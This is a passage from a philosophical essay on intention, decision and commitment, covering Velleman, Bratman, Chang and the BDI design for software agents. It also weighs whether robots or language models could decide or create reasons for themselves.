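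The same fault is easy to produce in a machine. If an agent's task list wrongly marks "book the flight" as scheduled, nothing in the system will lead to a booking, even though the entries in its memory may all be consistent.

### Do people vote because they said they would?

Velleman's theory depends on the factual claim that expecting to do something makes people more likely to do it. He cites an experiment reported in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987). On the evening before the 1984 presidential election, the researchers telephoned students at Ohio State University. They reached 60 who had registered to vote at the campus precinct and checked that each knew where and when to vote. They picked 32 of these students at random and asked whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. Official records showed that 26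 of them (81%) voted, compared with 16 of the other 28 (57%).

This is a large effect from a single question, but the evidence for it is weak. The result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant after a standard correction for small samples. In a companion experiment with 62 unregistered students, those who predicted whether they would register did so about 10 percentage points more often, a difference that chance could easily explain. The callers also asked everyone who expected to vote to give their most important reason for voting, so the experiment could not separate the effect of predicting from that of giving a reason.

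In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) repeated the experiment with a sample nearly ten times as large. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, the researchers telephoned registered voters in a New England town before the presidential primary of March 2000. Some people predicted whether they would vote, some named the most important reason for voting, and some did both. A control group answered only questions about themselves, such as their age. Turnout did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

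The largest test was during the 2008 Pennsylvania Democratic primary. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, randomly assigned 287,228 registered Democrats to receive no call or one of three kinds of call. Only about a quarter of the people called took part, so Nickerson and Rogers also estimated the effect on the people reached.

| Call | Turnout of everyone assigned to it | Estimated effect on people reached |
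|---|---|---|
| No call | 42.9% | |
| Reminder to vote | 42.8% | −0.2 points |
| Reminder, and "do you intend to vote?" | 43.4% | +2.0 points |
| The same, and three questions about when and how | 43.8% | +4.1 points |

The margin of error on the 2-point figure is about −1 to +5, so the question about intention may have had a small effect or none, but nothing close to the 24 points found in 1984. The longer call, which had people say when they would vote, where they would set out from and what they would be doing just before, did raise turnout. Nearly all of that gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points. Voters who shared a household were more likely to have answers to the planning questions already, and Nickerson and Rogers suggest that they had made their plans in conversation at home.

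Besides asking people whether they will vote, psychologists have asked whether they will exercise, give blood or buy a particular product. They call any resulting change in behaviour the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with almost 55,000 participants and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.15. The effect was weaker outside the laboratory (0.17, against 0.38 inside it) and among non-students (0.12, against 0.31 among students).

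Spangenberg and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*. They analysed 104 studies with more than two million participants and found consistent, significant changes in behaviour, according to UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016). Both reviews found that asking has some effect on average, but they differ over why. Spangenberg attributes it to the discomfort people feel when they fail to do what they said they should, which is close to Velleman's motive of consistency. When Wood and colleagues rated how uncomfortable such a failure would be in each study, the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. This is only weak evidence against Spangenberg's explanation, because the ratings were guesses at what participants felt.

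### Acting out a feeling one thinks one has

Velleman's other evidence, which he reviews in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy* (2000), concerns people who misidentify what they feel. In the best-known experiment, from 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer told volunteers that they were testing how a vitamin affected vision, but gave two thirds of them adrenaline and the rest a salt solution. They warned only some of the adrenaline group that their hands might tremble and their hearts race. Each volunteer then spent time with an actor who posed as another volunteer and became either angry or giddy. Those who had received adrenaline without a warning joined in with the actor's mood much more than the others did. Schachter and Singer's explanation was that these people took their arousal for anger or euphoria and behaved accordingly.

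Velleman acknowledges that other researchers have repeatedly criticised the methods of this experiment, and he puts more weight on later work by Dolf Zillmann and others. In that work, someone provoked the participants, who then exercised hard and got a chance to retaliate. Those who retaliated some time after the exercise did so more severely than those who retaliated straight away. A follow-up experiment suggested why. There is a period after exercise when people are still aroused but no longer notice that the exercise is the cause. Participants who saw erotic material during that period reported more sexual arousal than those who saw it earlier or later. The angry participants had probably mistaken the after-effects of exercise for anger in the same way.

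Velleman values these studies because they exclude the explanation that people simply want to live up to a flattering description. People who say they will vote, or children who become tidier after a teacher calls them tidy, may have that motive, but few people are flattered to learn that they are angry. However, in experiments like Schachter and Singer's, the manipulation often changes what participants do more than what they say they feel. The psychologist Daryl Bem inferred that they acted first and labelled the feeling afterwards. Velleman replies that people may identify a feeling before they can name it, which is possible but hard to test.

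Even if Velleman is right about the order of events, the participants didn't decide anything by misidentifying their arousal. His definition requires an agent to understand that her belief will help to bring about her act, and the participants didn't know that a belief about their feelings was affecting their behaviour. The experiments are evidence for the motive that is supposed to make intentions effective, but they aren't examples of intentions producing action.

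### What a weak effect does to the theory

The voting experiments are a poor test of Velleman's definition, whatever their results. Many people who say "yes" to a caller have already decided to vote, so the question gives them no new belief. Others say it out of politeness, without believing it. This may partly explain the finding in the title of a 2013 paper, *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*. Velleman also expects a belief about one's next act to matter only when one's other motives are fairly evenly balanced. Few people are usually that undecided about voting, so he should probably predict a small average effect.

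If this defence stops weak results from counting against the theory, it also stops the strong result of 1984 from counting in its favour, and Velleman used that result as evidence that people live out their own predictions. He can still point to the misattribution studies and to everyday cases, such as the person who says "I'm going home" to get herself moving. These make it plausible that self-descriptions sometimes influence behaviour, but they fall well short of showing that such influence is what makes something a decision.

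A finding that people's expectations *never* help to cause their acts would be much more serious. People clearly have intentions, so intentions would have to be something other than self-fulfilling beliefs. Velleman has said that his arguments might be of interest even then, because they would still describe a possible agent, such as Gilbert. But part of the case for calling Gilbert's beliefs about his next act "decisions" is the claim that human decisions are the same sort of thing, and the finding would undermine that claim.

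### When a machine's forecast of itself is a decision

Many machines forecast their own behaviour. A phone may display that it will shut down in ten minutes, and the display has no effect on when it shuts down. But a forecast can also cause what it predicts. Suppose a monitoring program predicts that its server will fail and then writes so many warnings to the disk that the server does fail. As with the insomniac, the forecast made itself true, but nothing in the program was directed at making it true.

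Now take a cleaning robot that writes "I will do the kitchen first" in its log and then begins with the kitchen. On Velleman's theory, the line states a decision only if several further things are true:

- Had the log said "hall" and everything else been the same, the robot would have begun with the hall.
- The robot arrived at the line by weighing something that bears on where to begin, for instance that the owner will soon want to cook.
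- It did not arrive at the line only by estimating where it was already going to begin.
- Its processing takes account of the fact that the line will steer it, and selects the line for that reason.

The last two conditions are especially hard to apply to language models, because their developers first train them to predict text. A model may write "I will book the afternoon train" because that is how such documents usually continue. If a surrounding program then books the train, the sentence has made itself true, but the model may have produced it the same way it would produce a sentence about a character in a novel. Velleman thinks decisions are predictions, so his theory doesn't disqualify the sentence for being one. It matters whether the model produced the sentence *because* the sentence would lead to the booking.

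One way to test this is to give the agent reliable information that its booking tool no longer works, so that announcing a booking can no longer lead to one. An agent that treats its announcements as decisions should stop announcing that it will book the train and settle on something it can still bring about, such as asking the customer to book. If it keeps writing the same sentence, it is probably continuing a familiar kind of document. Passing the test would not prove that the agent decides, since it could be imitating the many people in its training text who change their plans when a tool breaks.

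Unlike a person, a software agent can be copied exactly. An engineer can run the copy with the same inputs and the same random numbers to find out what the agent will announce before it does. This need not deprive the agent of epistemic freedom, because it could still make any of several announcements true, whereas the engineer's forecast is correct only if it matches the announcement the agent makes. If she shows the agent her forecast, it has an input that the copy did not have, and it may announce something else.

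## Coherence as the measure of a good reason

An agent that could make any of several announcements come true still has to choose one. Velleman holds that it should choose the act that would make the most sense as the next step in its story. On his view, a consideration is a reason for an act if the act would make sense in light of it.

*Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014) discusses the 2009 book in which Velleman developed this idea at length. Clark explains that when Velleman says an act "makes sense", he means that the agent's motives, habits and traits would explain it, not that it is sensible. Suppose a colleague invites Anna to a party, but she is tired and dislikes crowds. These facts would explain her staying at home, so they are reasons for her to do so.

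If Velleman's account works, it explains what it is for something to favour an act without assuming that anything is good, right or appropriate. A machine could then find out what it has reason to do by working out which of its possible acts its own states would best explain.

### A circle and a way out

Velleman cannot explain why a story makes sense by pointing to the characters' reasons, because that explanation would be circular. If a woman runs out of a burning house, people would often say the story makes sense because she had a good reason to run. But on Velleman's view, she has that reason because running makes sense, so the reason can't also explain why running makes sense. He raises this problem near the end of *The Self as Narrator* and concludes that coherence must have some basis that doesn't involve reasons.

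For both people and Gilbert, that basis is causal explanation. People look for the act that their motives would best explain, without having to know beforehand what there is reason to do.

A smaller loop remains, which Velleman accepts. When Gilbert says that he is "hereby" heading for the library, he describes himself as going there partly because going fits his story. So his tendency to do what makes sense is part of what makes the trip make sense. Velleman thinks this is harmless as long as something else comes first:

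1. A subroutine is bidding for a trip to the library, which would explain Gilbert's going there.
2. The trip therefore makes sense, so he has a reason to make it.
3. Gilbert tends to do what makes sense, and this tendency now helps to explain the trip too.

If there were only step 3, every destination would be equally coherent, since Gilbert could say of any of them that he was going there because it fitted his story.

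Whether this gets rid of the circle depends on what kind of explanation motives provide. Thirst explains why Anna drank a glass of water, but not why she poured it on the floor. A natural account of the difference is that drinking is a reasonable thing for a thirsty person to do. But if thirst explains drinking only because it is a reason to drink, the account is circular again. Velleman needs thirst to explain drinking simply as a cause that regularly has that effect. This is easier to grant for Gilbert, since a list of his subroutines and their usual effects need not mention what is reasonable. It is disputable for human beings. Davidson thought that reasons explain actions both by causing them and by showing what the agent saw in them.

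### Two kinds of coherence

Telling a good story is different from giving a full causal explanation, but Velleman did not separate the two at first. According to Ward, he introduced stories as a more attractive way of describing the causal-psychological coherence he had been writing about since 1989. Critics had complained that his theory made people too intellectual, always psychologising about themselves. In a 2007 article that Ward quotes, Velleman admits he had hoped that talk of stories would win these critics over, because people would rather think of themselves as the novelists of their own lives than as studying themselves "like a rat in a maze".

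By then he had come to think that stories provide a different kind of understanding. In "Narrative Explanation" (2003), he argued that a series of events becomes a story by taking its audience through a familiar sequence of emotions, which he called an emotional cadence. The beginning arouses a feeling, the middle complicates it and the end resolves it.

Only some emotions can end a story. Fear and anger usually drive people to do something that removes the cause, so they tend not to last. Grief and gratification don't have this effect, so a story can end on them. The final emotion is also a response to the earlier events. Triumph at the end of a story is triumph at ambitions realised and worries overcome, and it leaves the audience with a single attitude to the whole series of events.

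Gilbert's log, for example, could record when the closet door locked, why it jammed and who opened it. That would explain everything that happened. On Velleman's definition, it would become a story if it made readers worry about Gilbert and then feel relieved when the door opened.

In 2007 Velleman concluded that practical reasoning has two aims, causal understanding and narrative understanding, which can compete. He also held that caring about narrative is part of human rationality, so that someone who manages his life like a stock portfolio lacks a virtue. By 2009, in *How We Get Along*, he had partly withdrawn this. He called narrative understanding an addition that is optional "to some extent", and held that it depends on causal-psychological understanding. In his example, the story of Oedipus works even though nobody explains why the prophecy came true, but it would make no sense if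 the audience couldn't understand why Oedipus behaves as he does in each scene.

### The unfinished thesis

Suppose a doctoral student has spent four years on a thesis and would need two more to finish it. She no longer wants an academic career, and an employer has offered her a job she would enjoy. She can't get the four years back whatever she does. Economists call this a sunk cost, and they regard it as a fallacy to count sunk costs in favour of carrying on. If she considers only what she can still gain or lose, she should leave.

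Many people in her position stay. Velleman thinks they do so because a project abandoned halfway has no emotional resolution, not even disappointment. If she kept dropping projects and relationships for better ones, she wouldn't know what parts of her life had been about. Similarly, he thinks people try to learn from a misfortune, when they could simply put it behind them, because learning from it gives it a place in a story that turns out better.

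This is a plausible account of why people carry on, but it doesn't show that they have a reason to. The student could also leave and tell a good story about it, in which she discovers she was in the wrong career and is glad she found out in time. Narrative coherence requires a satisfying ending, and a person with a little imagination can usually find one for either choice.

It is also unclear whether the two kinds of coherence conflict here. If the student badly wants her four years to have led somewhere, that wish is one of her motives and would help explain her staying, so staying might be the more coherent act in the causal-psychological sense too. The two conflict only if narrative coherence matters apart from how strongly she wants it. After 2009, Velleman has difficulty saying that it does. Ward points out that on the later view, someone who carries on because it makes a better story,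 when her other motives favor something else, falls short of the only standard that really matters.

### Ward's reversal

Ward thinks Velleman went wrong by putting causal-psychological understanding first. When Velleman treated the two kinds of coherence as one, his arguments for the authority of reason also applied to stories. Once he separated them, he needed a new argument to show that a drive to complete emotional patterns is a form of reason, since myths and fantasies can be satisfying without being rational. He still had no account of where a general drive to act reasonably comes from.

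Ward tries to solve both problems by deriving causal-psychological understanding from narrative understanding. He observes that people can follow an emotional cadence without explaining anybody's behaviour. A listener can feel that a melody is about to come to rest. A baby playing peek-a-boo expects the face to reappear and is delighted when it does, long before the baby can reliably work out what other people intend. Ward then describes how one could build an agent from this beginning:

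1. Start with a creature that has several competing drives.
2. Give it emotions, which he treats as pleasant or unpleasant states of the body that direct attention to parts of its situation.
3. Let these emotions follow one another in patterns that the creature can learn to expect.
4. Make it like events that fit a familiar pattern and dislike events that don't.
5. Make it sociable, so that it wants to please others.
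6. Bring it up among creatures who explain one another by beliefs and desires, with carers who tell it stories.

The creature learns which behaviour its companions can understand. Because they are happier when it behaves that way, and it wants them to be happy, it comes to want to act in ways that make sense to them. It eventually develops something like the drive that Velleman assumed from the start.

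This is a more practical design than Velleman's, but it leaves gaps. Step 6 requires a community that already explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, and Ward relies on other researchers' proposals for how the first such community could have arisen. He also leaves the evidence for his account as a whole to another occasion. Finally, the order in which people acquire two abilities doesn't settle which depends on the other. A person may need stories to become reasonable but not to remain so, just as children learn to count on their fingers even though arithmetic doesn't depend on fingers.

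The disagreement matters a great deal for a machine that has no emotions.

| View | What coherence requires | Could a machine without emotions act for reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Velleman's early view | Acts that the agent's states would explain | Yes |
| Velleman in 2007 | The same, and a satisfying emotional pattern | Yes, but it would lack a virtue open to human beings |
| Velleman in 2009 | Acts that the agent's states would explain, with stories partly optional | Yes |
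| Ward | An emotional grasp of patterns, from which the rest develops | Not if it has to develop as his creature does |

A language model has learned from many human stories and can often tell which ending readers would find satisfying. That gives it information about emotional cadences, which is part of what step 3 provides. Step 4 requires more, because the creature has to *like* it when a pattern is completed. Gilbert is a borderline case because his fear subroutine turns his processing towards ways of escape, much as an emotion directs attention, but nothing in its description implies that the state is unpleasant. If Ward is right about what agents need, Velleman can't set aside the question of feeling as easily as he set aside consciousness. But Ward has described one route to a drive for intelligibility, and he hasn't shown that an engineer couldn't find another.

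### Strawson's denial

People who don't live by stories pose a problem for the view that acting for reasons requires narrative coherence. In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson says he is one of them and has "absolutely no sense" of his life as a narrative. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up towards him. He knows that it happened to the same human being, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now.

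Strawson rejects the popular claims that people normally experience their lives as stories and that they must do so to live well. He thinks philosophers who defend these claims are generalising from their own temperaments. He answers the suspicion that people like him can't be loyal by citing Montaigne, who complained of a grotesquely bad memory and thought himself better at friendship than at anything else.

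Velleman's theory needs only small, separate stories, not the story of a whole life. But Strawson also finds it trivial to call a small task like making coffee a narrative because one has to think ahead and do things in the right order. Velleman's claim is less trivial, because he holds that a person's running account of what she is doing as she makes coffee helps to cause what she does next, and this could turn out to be false.

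Menary (2008), in *Embodied Narratives*, argues that skilled action does not depend on following a description of what to do. A learner may drive that way, but an experienced driver changes gear without consulting any description. Menary thinks people act first and can turn what they did into a story afterwards. In the symposium, Velleman holds that self-understanding operates mostly unconsciously. A writer, for instance, can put her thoughts in an order that makes psychological sense without thinking about her psychology. This answers the objection, but it makes the theory harder to test on people. A robot is easier to test, since an engineer can delete its running account of what it is doing and see whether it behaves any differently.

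Ward replies to Strawson that someone could be trying to complete emotional patterns without noticing it. He thinks Strawson must now explain why a person who runs his life like a stock portfolio seems to be missing something. But this impression, even if correct, is not evidence about what moves Strawson. Living without a story also doesn't mean living like an investor. Strawson praises happy-go-lucky lives, in which people see what comes along. It would be more informative to find out whether people like him abandon half-finished projects more easily than others do. In 2009, Velleman cited Strawson's self-description as evidence that narrative understanding is partly optional.

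Strawson's case mainly damages the view that agents need *narrative* coherence, since he can still act in ways that his motives and traits explain. But he also raises a worry that affects any self-description. People change their memories a little each time they recall them, and Strawson infers that the more someone tells her own story, the further she is likely to drift from the truth.

### Coherent and wrong

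Prescott Lecky, a psychologist whose theory of personality appeared in 1945, described an intelligent student who can't learn to spell. The student has accepted that he is a poor speller, and extra lessons no longer help. "He misspells words for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief", Lecky wrote, because both spelling well and stealing would conflict with the student's idea of himself. In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, Velleman calls this exaggerated but hopes it is basically right, since he would like a single motive to explain both kinds of behaviour.

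If it is right, the student seems to have a reason to misspell. Velleman can reply that a self-image has to be true as well as coherent. He needs some such requirement because people readily restore coherence by changing their beliefs. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, participants did a very tedious task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $20 to say so still thought the task was tedious, while those paid only $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed it. On the interpretation that Velleman favours, a dollar didn't seem enough to explain the lie, so they changed their opinion until their remark made sense. Other researchers have repeated the result many times but still disagree about the explanation.

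Requiring truth rules out some false self-images. In his reply to the philosopher Tamar Schapiro, Velleman says that believing you are brave can be acceptable if it makes you brave, and is a failure if it doesn't. But the student's belief that he is a poor speller has made him one. Velleman can object to it only if the student would still like to spell well, because misspelling then fits badly with one of his own motives.

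Schapiro raises a different difficulty with an example in which she sits down determined to grade a stack of papers and spends the hour browsing the web. She might well have predicted this, so an action can be predictable without making sense. Velleman agrees. He thinks her natural reaction, "I don't know what I've been doing!", shows the kind of failure to make sense that he has in mind. But she is easily distracted, and that trait explains the browsing very well. Velleman must therefore give her plan to grade the papers more weight than her distractibility, and the idea of a good explanation doesn't by itself provide that weighting.

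Suppose a man drops his friends, sells his piano and eats the same dinner every night so that he always knows what he is doing and why. Velleman's reply to Clark is that a rational agent does something only if it makes sense *and* he has some other motive for doing it. He doesn't perform as many intelligible acts as possible, just as a rational believer doesn't collect as many truths as possible. While the man still loves his friends, dropping them makes little sense. If he loses those attachments, though, his empty life becomes perfectly coherent. An engineer could produce the same result by rewarding a robot only when its behaviour matches its log. The robot could write "I will stay on the charger" every morning and stay there. Gilbert doesn't end up like this because his other subroutines keep bidding for trips.

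A contented swindler is a harder case for Velleman. Cheating a widow fits the man's greed, his habits and his pride in his work, so on this account he has reason to do it. Clark notes that even if every agent wants to understand himself, what he must do to succeed may always depend on desires he merely happens to have. Velleman answers that people also have to make sense to one another, and that communities who try to do so will, over a very long time, develop something like a morality. But as Clark observes, this may show only that people will gradually acquire desires that favour acting morally. It doesn't give today's swindler a reason to stop. Williams faced the same complaint, as does anyone who ties reasons to motives, and some philosophers accept that the swindler may have no such reason. Coherence could therefore make a machine an agent with reasons without making it safe or decent.

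The philosopher Justin D'Arms argues that making sense and being appropriate are different things. For example, a man might laugh at a weak joke because he is attracted to the woman telling it. His laughter makes sense, but the joke isn't funny, even by his own standards. Velleman answers that one should discount influences such as drink or attraction, which affect many different reactions in predictable ways. On his view, a joke is funny if laughing at it would make sense without them.

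This answer probably does not extend to unwise acts. Suppose a man who loves risk and thinks of himself as a great gambler drinks some wine and bets his savings on a very unlikely result. We can discount the wine, but not his love of risk, which is part of his character and the best explanation of the bet. If he also wants a secure old age, Velleman can say that the bet fits badly with that desire. Otherwise, Velleman has to say that the man has good reason to bet. According to Clark, Setiya rejects this whole account of reasons because he thinks Velleman is wrong about what action aims at. One can also reject it because of the example alone, by holding that the near-certainty of losing everything counts against the bet whatever the gambler is like.

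## Whether committing to a plan gives a system a reason to carry it out

People often go ahead with a plan partly because they have already adopted it. If Anna decided on Monday to take the late train on Friday, she doesn't compare the trains again on Friday afternoon. Her decision helps explain why she takes the late train, but philosophers disagree about whether it also gives her a reason to take that train. The disagreement bears on machines because since the 1980s engineers have been building programs that adopt plans and stick to them.

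### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman, who rejects Velleman's view that intentions are beliefs, identifies them by what they do in a person's thinking. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Carla, for example, intends to visit Lisbon in May but hasn't yet chosen a flight or a hotel. Her intention affects her later thinking in several ways:

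- It poses a problem about means. She now has to work out how to get to Lisbon.
- It filters her options. When a friend invites her to Oslo for the same week, she can want to visit both cities, but she can't plan to visit Oslo without giving up Lisbon.
- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't ask herself every morning whether to go, though she would if she heard that Lisbon had flooded.

The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists the norms that guide this kind of thinking. Consistency requires that Carla be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. Agglomerativity requires that if she intends to visit Lisbon and intends to finish a report that week, she can rationally intend to do both. Means-end coherence requires her to settle on a way to get to Lisbon in time, and stability requires her not to change her mind too easily.

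Bratman argues that planning is valuable because people have too little time and attention to work out the best act at every moment, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their later selves. A being with unlimited attention and nobody to coordinate with might have little use for plans.

### The belief-desire-intention design

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because robots and other programs have limits too. In the belief-desire-intention design, or BDI, a program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it would like to bring about and what it has settled on doing. A delivery robot built this way repeats a cycle like this one:

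1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages.
2. It drops any intention that it has completed or that has become hopeless or pointless.
3. It lists the goals that it could pursue without upsetting its remaining intentions.
4. It adopts one of them as a new intention.
5. It works out the next step towards what it intends, and takes that step.

The program saves effort in step 3 because it ignores every option that conflicts with what it has already settled.

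Designers need to say exactly when such a program should give up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, proposed a logical definition in 1990 that they meant both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They defined how committed an agent is to a goal by the conditions under which it may drop that goal. In simplified notation, an agent has a persistent goal *p*, relative to a background condition *q*, when all of the following hold:

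- Goal(later *p*): it has chosen a course of events in which *p* comes true at some point.
- Bel(not *p*): it believes that *p* is not true yet.
- It keeps Goal(later *p*) at least until Bel(*p*), Bel(never *p*) or Bel(not *q*).

A robot delivering a parcel to a customer may stop trying once it believes that she has the parcel, that she can never get it, or that she has cancelled the order. Without the last condition, the robot would keep trying to deliver a parcel she no longer wanted.

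An intention to perform an act *a* is then a persistent goal of a particular kind:

Intend(*a*) = a persistent goal of having done *a* while believing, just beforehand, that one was about to do *a*.

The belief clause excludes accidents. If the robot goes to the wrong house by mistake and the customer happens to be staying there, she gets her parcel, but the robot has not done what it intended. Velleman also connects intention with belief, but unlike Cohen and Levesque, he requires the belief to help cause the act.

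Other designers chose different rules for when an agent gives up an intention. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished agents that keep an intention until they believe they have achieved it, agents that also drop it if they believe it is impossible, and agents that drop it as soon as they no longer have the goal behind it. An engineer can choose among these rules according to how quickly a robot's surroundings change.

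These rules all concern how long a goal lasts. A program satisfies Cohen and Levesque's definition if an entry for the goal stays in its memory and keeps producing attempts to achieve it until one of three other entries appears. Satisfying the definition doesn't show whether the goal was worth pursuing, or whether adopting it made it more worth pursuing.

### The bootstrapping objection

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer in 20 minutes by a canal path or in 26 by a hill road, and the routes are otherwise alike. A scoring error leads it to commit to the hill road. Does that commitment give it a new reason to take the hill road?

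If committing created a strong enough reason, the robot would now be right to take the slower road. It would also have been right to drive into the canal if it had committed to that. An agent could justify any plan by adopting it, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the example of someone who intends to cut off his thumb at noon, an intention that doesn't give him a reason to do so.

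Saying that the new reason is weak doesn't help much. If committing to the slower route were worth two minutes of travel time, the canal path would still be better by four. But the commitment would make the slower route the better choice whenever the routes differed by only one minute, and committing to cut off the thumb would still create some reason to do it.

In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether intentions give reasons for action. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think that intending an end gives one a reason to take the means to it. T. M. Scanlon and Chang think that intentions can give reasons only when the agent has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Bratman and John Broome reject both views because they allow bootstrapping. Brunero offers a new version of the bootstrapping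 objection that applies even to Scanlon and Chang's view.

*The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller, 2013) distinguishes several versions of the objection and argues that none of them refutes the view that mental attitudes can be reasons. One reply to the objection is that only plans that result from sound deliberation give reasons. The robot would then have no new reason to take the hill road, because it chose that road by mistake. However, sound deliberation usually selects what the agent already had sufficient reason to do, so on this view the extra reason matters mainly if the agent is later tempted to change course.

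### Broome's answer: coherence without a reason

If adopting a plan gives no reason to carry it out, we still need to explain what is wrong with someone who adopts a plan and then ignores it. Broome's answer concerns the scope of the word "ought". *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* (2014) explains it with the case of someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt for her money. If you want to poison her, you ought to use cyanide, and you do want to poison her. It seems to follow that you ought to give her cyanide, which is plainly false. Two principles are easy to confuse here:

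- Narrow scope: if you intend the end, then you ought to take the means.
- Wide scope: you ought to see to it that, if you intend the end, you take the means.

The poisoner's argument requires the narrow principle. Someone can satisfy the wide one equally well by buying cyanide or by giving up the plan. The robot on its way to the customer can likewise restore coherence by turning towards the hill or by dropping the hill road from its plan. Scanlon calls this kind of demand structural rationality, because it concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, not whether any of them is good.

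Committing to a plan probably at least requires a system's other instructions to fit that plan. A machine can meet or violate this requirement whether or not it has any normative reasons. For example, a robot violates it if its plan includes the hill road but its steering instructions lead to the canal. Whether that makes the robot irrational or just faulty depends on whether it is an agent.

But this kind of coherence can't replace Bratman's norm of stability. A robot that switched to a new plan every minute could have plans that fit together at each moment and still never deliver anything. It is also unclear why anyone should care about coherence for its own sake. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) examines why the planning norms are norms of rationality at all, and whether a planning agent would still accept them after reflecting on them. Planners who ignore the norms get less done, which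 explains why the general habit of following them is good. But the aunt is better off if the poisoner is incoherent and forgets the cyanide, so defending the general habit doesn't supply a reason to follow the norms in every case.

### What changes once the robot sets out

The consequences of a commitment can also supply ordinary reasons. Chang describes someone who intends to go to the store and drives halfway there. She now has a reason to continue that she lacked at home, because the store is closer. Bratman calls these snowball effects.

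We can calculate the effect for the robot. After *t* minutes on the hill road it has 26 − *t* minutes left. If it turns back, it needs *t* minutes to return and 20 more along the canal. Continuing is faster when

26 − *t* < 20 + *t*,

which is true once *t* is more than 3. After eight minutes, for example, the robot needs 18 minutes to go on and 28 to turn back. This isn't the fallacy of counting sunk costs, because the calculation includes only the time that remains. But the reason comes from where the robot is. A robot that somebody had carried to the same spot would have just as much reason to continue, without ever having committed to anything.

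The time spent reconsidering also matters. Suppose checking for a better route takes a minute and has a one in ten chance of saving six minutes. The robot can expect to save 0.6 minutes and will certainly lose one, so it shouldn't check. This favours not reconsidering, which is different from favouring the hill road. In later work, Bratman suggested that an intention can be a reason not to reconsider, though Chang reads this reason as coming from the norms of rationality that call for stable intentions.

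If the robot can check its plan in a hundredth of a second, it should check very often. Stability therefore matters less for a fast machine than for a person, at least to the extent that it matters because thinking takes time and effort. But a robot that checks often may keep switching between two nearly equal routes and make little progress on either. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that stability as Bratman describes it isn't enough and adds a norm of plasticity, mainly for cases in which an agent abandons a plan *without* reconsidering it. Such cases should interest designers, because programs can lose track of a plan without deciding against it.

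### Chang's power to create reasons

Chang agrees that intentions do not create reasons, but thinks commitments of another kind do. For example, you have no special reason to give Harry the last $50 he needs for a theatre ticket if he is only your barista, but you may well have one if you have committed yourself to him as a partner.

Chang concludes that committing to Harry means *willing* that his interests be a reason for you, and that under the right conditions this willing makes them one. She rejects several other accounts of such a commitment. It isn't a belief that the relationship has special value, because two people with the same evidence can rationally differ over whether to commit but not over what to believe. It isn't a desire, because nobody can come to want something just by deciding to. An endorsement of one's own desires would be directed at oneself and not at Harry. Like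 the plan to cut off a thumb, a general plan to help Harry doesn't explain why there is a reason to do what is planned.

Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, compares creating a reason by committing to stipulating that a nonsense word, "corisplay", means the sound of leaves rustling in the wind. The word has that meaning only for the person who stipulated it, and people can likewise create reasons only for themselves. But someone who breaks her own rule about a word is mistaken only relative to that rule, whereas someone who ignores a reason she has created fails to respond to a real reason. Chang attributes this difference to people putting their "very agency" behind what they commit to.

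Chang holds that people can use this power to settle a choice only when their other reasons leave the options *on a par*. Suppose that a career in law and a career in philosophy seem about equally attractive to you. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice. Usually it doesn't, so the careers are not equal, and neither is better. Chang says that they are on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She calls a choice between such options a hard choice. You can settle it by committing to one career, or you can drift into one without committing to it.

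So committing to the hill road can't justify taking it, because the canal path is better. If the canal path were quick but took the robot past a noisy school, and the hill road were slow but peaceful, the routes might be on a par, and then a commitment could give the robot a reason to prefer one. Chang's theory avoids the worst kind of bootstrapping in this way, but some bootstrapping remains, since the agent still creates a reason by an act that no reason guided. Chang accepts this and says that creating reasons is "just something you do".

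Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, raise two further difficulties. First, people also use such powers when their options are not on a par, for instance when they promise to do something they should do anyway. Second, a similar problem may arise again after a commitment. Someone who has committed to favouring option P over option R can later face a choice between P and a slightly better version of R, and those may also be on a par.

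### Whether a machine could commit in Chang's sense

Cohen and Levesque define intention, and on Chang's view, intending to do something does not create a reason to do it. A BDI program can therefore satisfy their definition without committing in Chang's sense.

According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang holds that machines, however sophisticated, cannot exercise for us the power to create reasons by committing. That follows from her general theory, on which nobody can create reasons for anyone else, so Anna's sister can't do it for Anna either. This leaves open whether a machine could create reasons for itself. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a stronger claim from a talk Chang gave in February 2025, that machines can predict how we would commit but can never replicate the ability to make reasons by committing.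 This claim needs a separate argument showing what a will is and why no machine could have one.

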